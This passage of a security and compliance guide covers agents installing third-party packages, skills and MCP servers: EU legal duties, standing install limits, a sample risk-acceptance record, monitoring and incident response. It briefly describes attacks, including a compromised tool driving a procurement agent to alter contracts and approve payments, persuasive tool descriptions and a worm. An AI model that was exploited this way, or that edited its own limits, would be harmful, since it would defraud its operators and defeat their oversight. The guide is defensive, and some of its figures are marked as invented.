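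The Act's original timetable applied Article 9 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers should check the current consolidated text before relying on these dates.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers that place software or connected devices on the EU market. From 11 December 2027, Article 13(5) requires them to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, explicitly including open-source ones, so that the components don't compromise the product's security. This duty would normally apply to a company that sells an agent with a bundled MCP server, but not to one that only uses the server internally.

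The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, even for products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for a vulnerability, and within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident.

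An organisation can't waive any of these duties, the security terms in a customer's contract, or other people's rights by accepting a risk internally. If a component leaks personal data, the organisation responsible for the data must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software is a product and its maker can't exclude liability to an injured person by contract.

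### When the agent chooses the component

An agent can't be held accountable for losses caused by a package it installs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges.

A person can still accept some installations in advance through a standing authorisation, which covers every component within stated limits. This example is for a tier 2 application, and its monthly number is invented.

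| Limit | The agent may install alone | The agent must stop and ask |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Packages | Skills, plugins, hooks and MCP servers |
| Registry | npm and PyPI, through the company's own mirror | Git repositories, direct downloads, any other registry |
| Version age | At least three days, or the exact version that an independent advisory names as a fix | Anything newer |
| Reach | The sandbox's existing files, credentials and destinations | An install script, or any new credential, folder or destination |
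| Tier | The application stays in tier 2 | The installation would raise the tier |
| Number | Up to 20 new packages a month | The 21st |

Skills always need a person because their instructions can direct everything the agent is allowed to do.

The monthly number is there because small risks add up. Bloom Security estimated that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine. If each package were new and had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm (an invented figure), the chance of at least one harmful package in a year would be 1 − 0.9999⁴²⁰⁰, or about 34%. At 20 packages a month, it would be about 2.4%. The proposed tier 3 limit of one serious loss in 1,000 years would allow only ten such packages a year, so a standing authorisation makes little sense for tier 3 unless isolation keeps the worst harm within tier 2.

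Software outside the agent has to enforce the limits, and the agent must not be able to edit them. The company's mirror can refuse packages that break the rules, while the sandbox blocks direct downloads.

When the agent stops to ask for approval, the approver should see the component's exact name, its publisher, the age of the version and the access requested, all taken directly from the registry and the sandbox. The agent's recommendation is weaker evidence because the agent has read the component author's description, and the joint guidance warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If nobody responds, the agent should do without the component or abandon the task.

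For each installation, the log should record the version, the task and the authorisation that allowed it. The agent also needs its own identity, because if it runs under a developer's account, the log will attribute its installations to the developer. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues NIST's series on how agents should identify themselves and receive permissions.

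### A completed acceptance record

*Safeguards Technical Assistance Memorandum Sample Self-Attestation*, a template from the US tax authority (IRS), has three basic elements: a written statement of risk acceptance, its terms and conditions, and an end date. NIST adds events that trigger a new review. The record below includes all of these for the calendar server on the developer's workstation, with all the controls described earlier. The server, dates and figures are invented.

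| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Calendar MCP server 1.4.2 from npm. The content hash and a lockfile covering all 61 packages are stored with this record |
| Purpose | Answers questions about the schedule and drafts invitations. Worth about $600 a year in staff time |
| Reach | One calendar, including guests' names and email addresses, and an agent with no other tools. No code, publishing tokens or other accounts |
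| Tier | 2 with the safeguards below, 3 without them |
| Evidence | A colleague read the server's code and tool descriptions on 26 November 2026. The attestation matches the expected repository, workflow and release branch. The version was 40 days old, with no known advisories |
| Gaps in the evidence | Nobody read the 60 dependencies, which had only an automated scan |
| Safeguards | Separate account and agent; virtual machine; install scripts blocked; connections to the calendar service only; proxy that holds a short-lived key; human approval for invitations and deletions |
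| Remaining risk | Worst credible loss $3,000, from a false answer or a harmful invitation approved by mistake. Chance 0.3% a year, a guess based on rates for skills. Expected loss $9 a year |
| Decision | Accepted on 1 December 2026, for this version on this workstation only |
| Conditions | The calendar agent gets no email account and no further tools |
| Owner | Head of engineering, who did not request the server |
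| Expiry | 1 June 2027, when the proxy stops supplying the calendar key |
| Withdraw at once if | The hash or tool descriptions change; the server tries to reach another address; an advisory names any of the 61 packages; the repository changes hands; someone breaks a condition or turns off a safeguard |
| Who can switch it off | Any engineer on call, without asking the owner |

The 0.3% annual chance of harm is the weakest number in the record, but the decision hardly depends on it, because the expected loss would exceed the server's $600 value only if that chance were above 20%. The decision depends much more on the $3,000 loss estimate, which is correct only while the safeguards work and the conditions hold, so breaking a condition ends the acceptance.

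The expiry date takes effect even if everyone forgets it, because the server can't reach the calendar without the key. The IRS sample authorises a system for three years, with quarterly reports on unresolved weaknesses. Three years is too long for most agent components, given how often Kraishan found silent changes in MCP servers.

NIST allows continuous monitoring to replace a fixed end date, but only after a complete initial review and with a working monitoring programme in place. An organisation that can't list where its components run isn't ready to drop the end date.

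### Monitoring

Someone has to watch for events that would end the acceptance. Software can compare new advisories with stored lockfiles every day, check hashes before the agent starts, and report blocked connections. A fake credential in the sandbox is also useful, because no legitimate component should use it.

The joint guidance recommends keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. But an attack can go unnoticed even when the logs are intact. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity, and the logs look normal. A monthly comparison of payments with signed contracts would be more likely to expose the fraud.

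NIST treats a failure to maintain monitoring as possible grounds for withdrawing an authorisation. The same rule suits components, because an owner whose daily advisory check has been broken for a month no longer knows whether the recorded risk is still correct.

### Response, in order

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which highly capable agents exceed their instructions on their own, mainly during training and evaluation. Its definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, but the practices build on ordinary incident response, and much of the same work applies when a component turns out to be malicious.

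1. Find every installation. Search lockfiles, acceptance records, agent logs, build machines and saved machine images for the affected versions. Also look for anything the component may have left elsewhere, such as the settings files that the Tensorlake worm wrote into shared repositories. Isolate each machine as soon as the search finds it, without waiting for a complete list.
2. Isolate. Disconnect the machine from the network and stop the agent from starting new work, but leave the machine switched on. Block the version in the company's mirror so that no other agent installs it. Uninstalling comes later, because it destroys evidence.
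3. Preserve evidence. Copy the memory, disk, logs, installed files and the agent's conversation history. The conversation may be the only record of an attack that consisted entirely of text. The registry may also delete the malicious version, so the company's copy could be the only one it can examine.
4. Replace credentials. Work from a clean machine and start with those that could harm other people, such as publishing tokens. Replace everything the component could have read, whether or not the logs show that it did. Then look for new keys or accounts that the attacker created with the old ones. ChainDrop's reaction to revoked tokens is a good reason to isolate machines before this step.
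5. Notify. Tell the affected people and customers, the registry, the component's maintainer and any authority that the law requires. Legal deadlines don't wait for the earlier steps, so someone should check them on the first day and send an incomplete report if necessary.
6. Decide again. The old acceptance is void even if a fixed version is available. The owner needs a new estimate, and should find out whether the original one was wrong about the likelihood, the reach or the safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA would also have organisations verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work.

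If a component may be stealing data, it is usually better to disconnect the machine from the network before collecting evidence, because more data could be lost in the meantime. NIST, NSA and CISA list evidence collection before shutting down unwanted activity, but leaving the disconnected machine on preserves most of the evidence. If disconnecting it could hurt someone, as it might with hospital equipment, staff need a tested manual fallback first.

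A drill shows whether the first step is realistic. Someone names a harmless package and measures how long the team takes to list every machine that runs it. If the list takes two days, an attacker would have that long to use stolen credentials.

### When acceptance has become a formality

A high approval rate is weak evidence of a problem, since most components are harmless. The dates on acceptances are better evidence. If acceptances are regularly dated after the installations they cover, people are documenting decisions they have already made. Renewing every acceptance in one afternoon, with no new evidence, suggests that the expiry dates aren't prompting anyone to reassess the risk.

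The problem can also show in the text of the records. The same sentence about remaining risk may appear for a calendar tool and a payment tool, every estimate may fall just below the limit, or the owner may have left the company. An owner who still works there should be able to name the worst credible loss without opening the file and remember at least one request they refused or sent back.

Conditions need checking too. If a record requires a sandbox, someone should confirm that the component is still running in one.

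An organisation can test the process by submitting harmless requests that break a written limit, such as a request for a version published an hour ago or for a tool that requires an unrelated credential. If the approvers catch all ten such requests, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If they approve six of the ten, their sign-off clearly provides little assurance, and the organisation should suspend new acceptances in tiers 3 and 4 and review the existing ones, starting with the components that have the widest reach.
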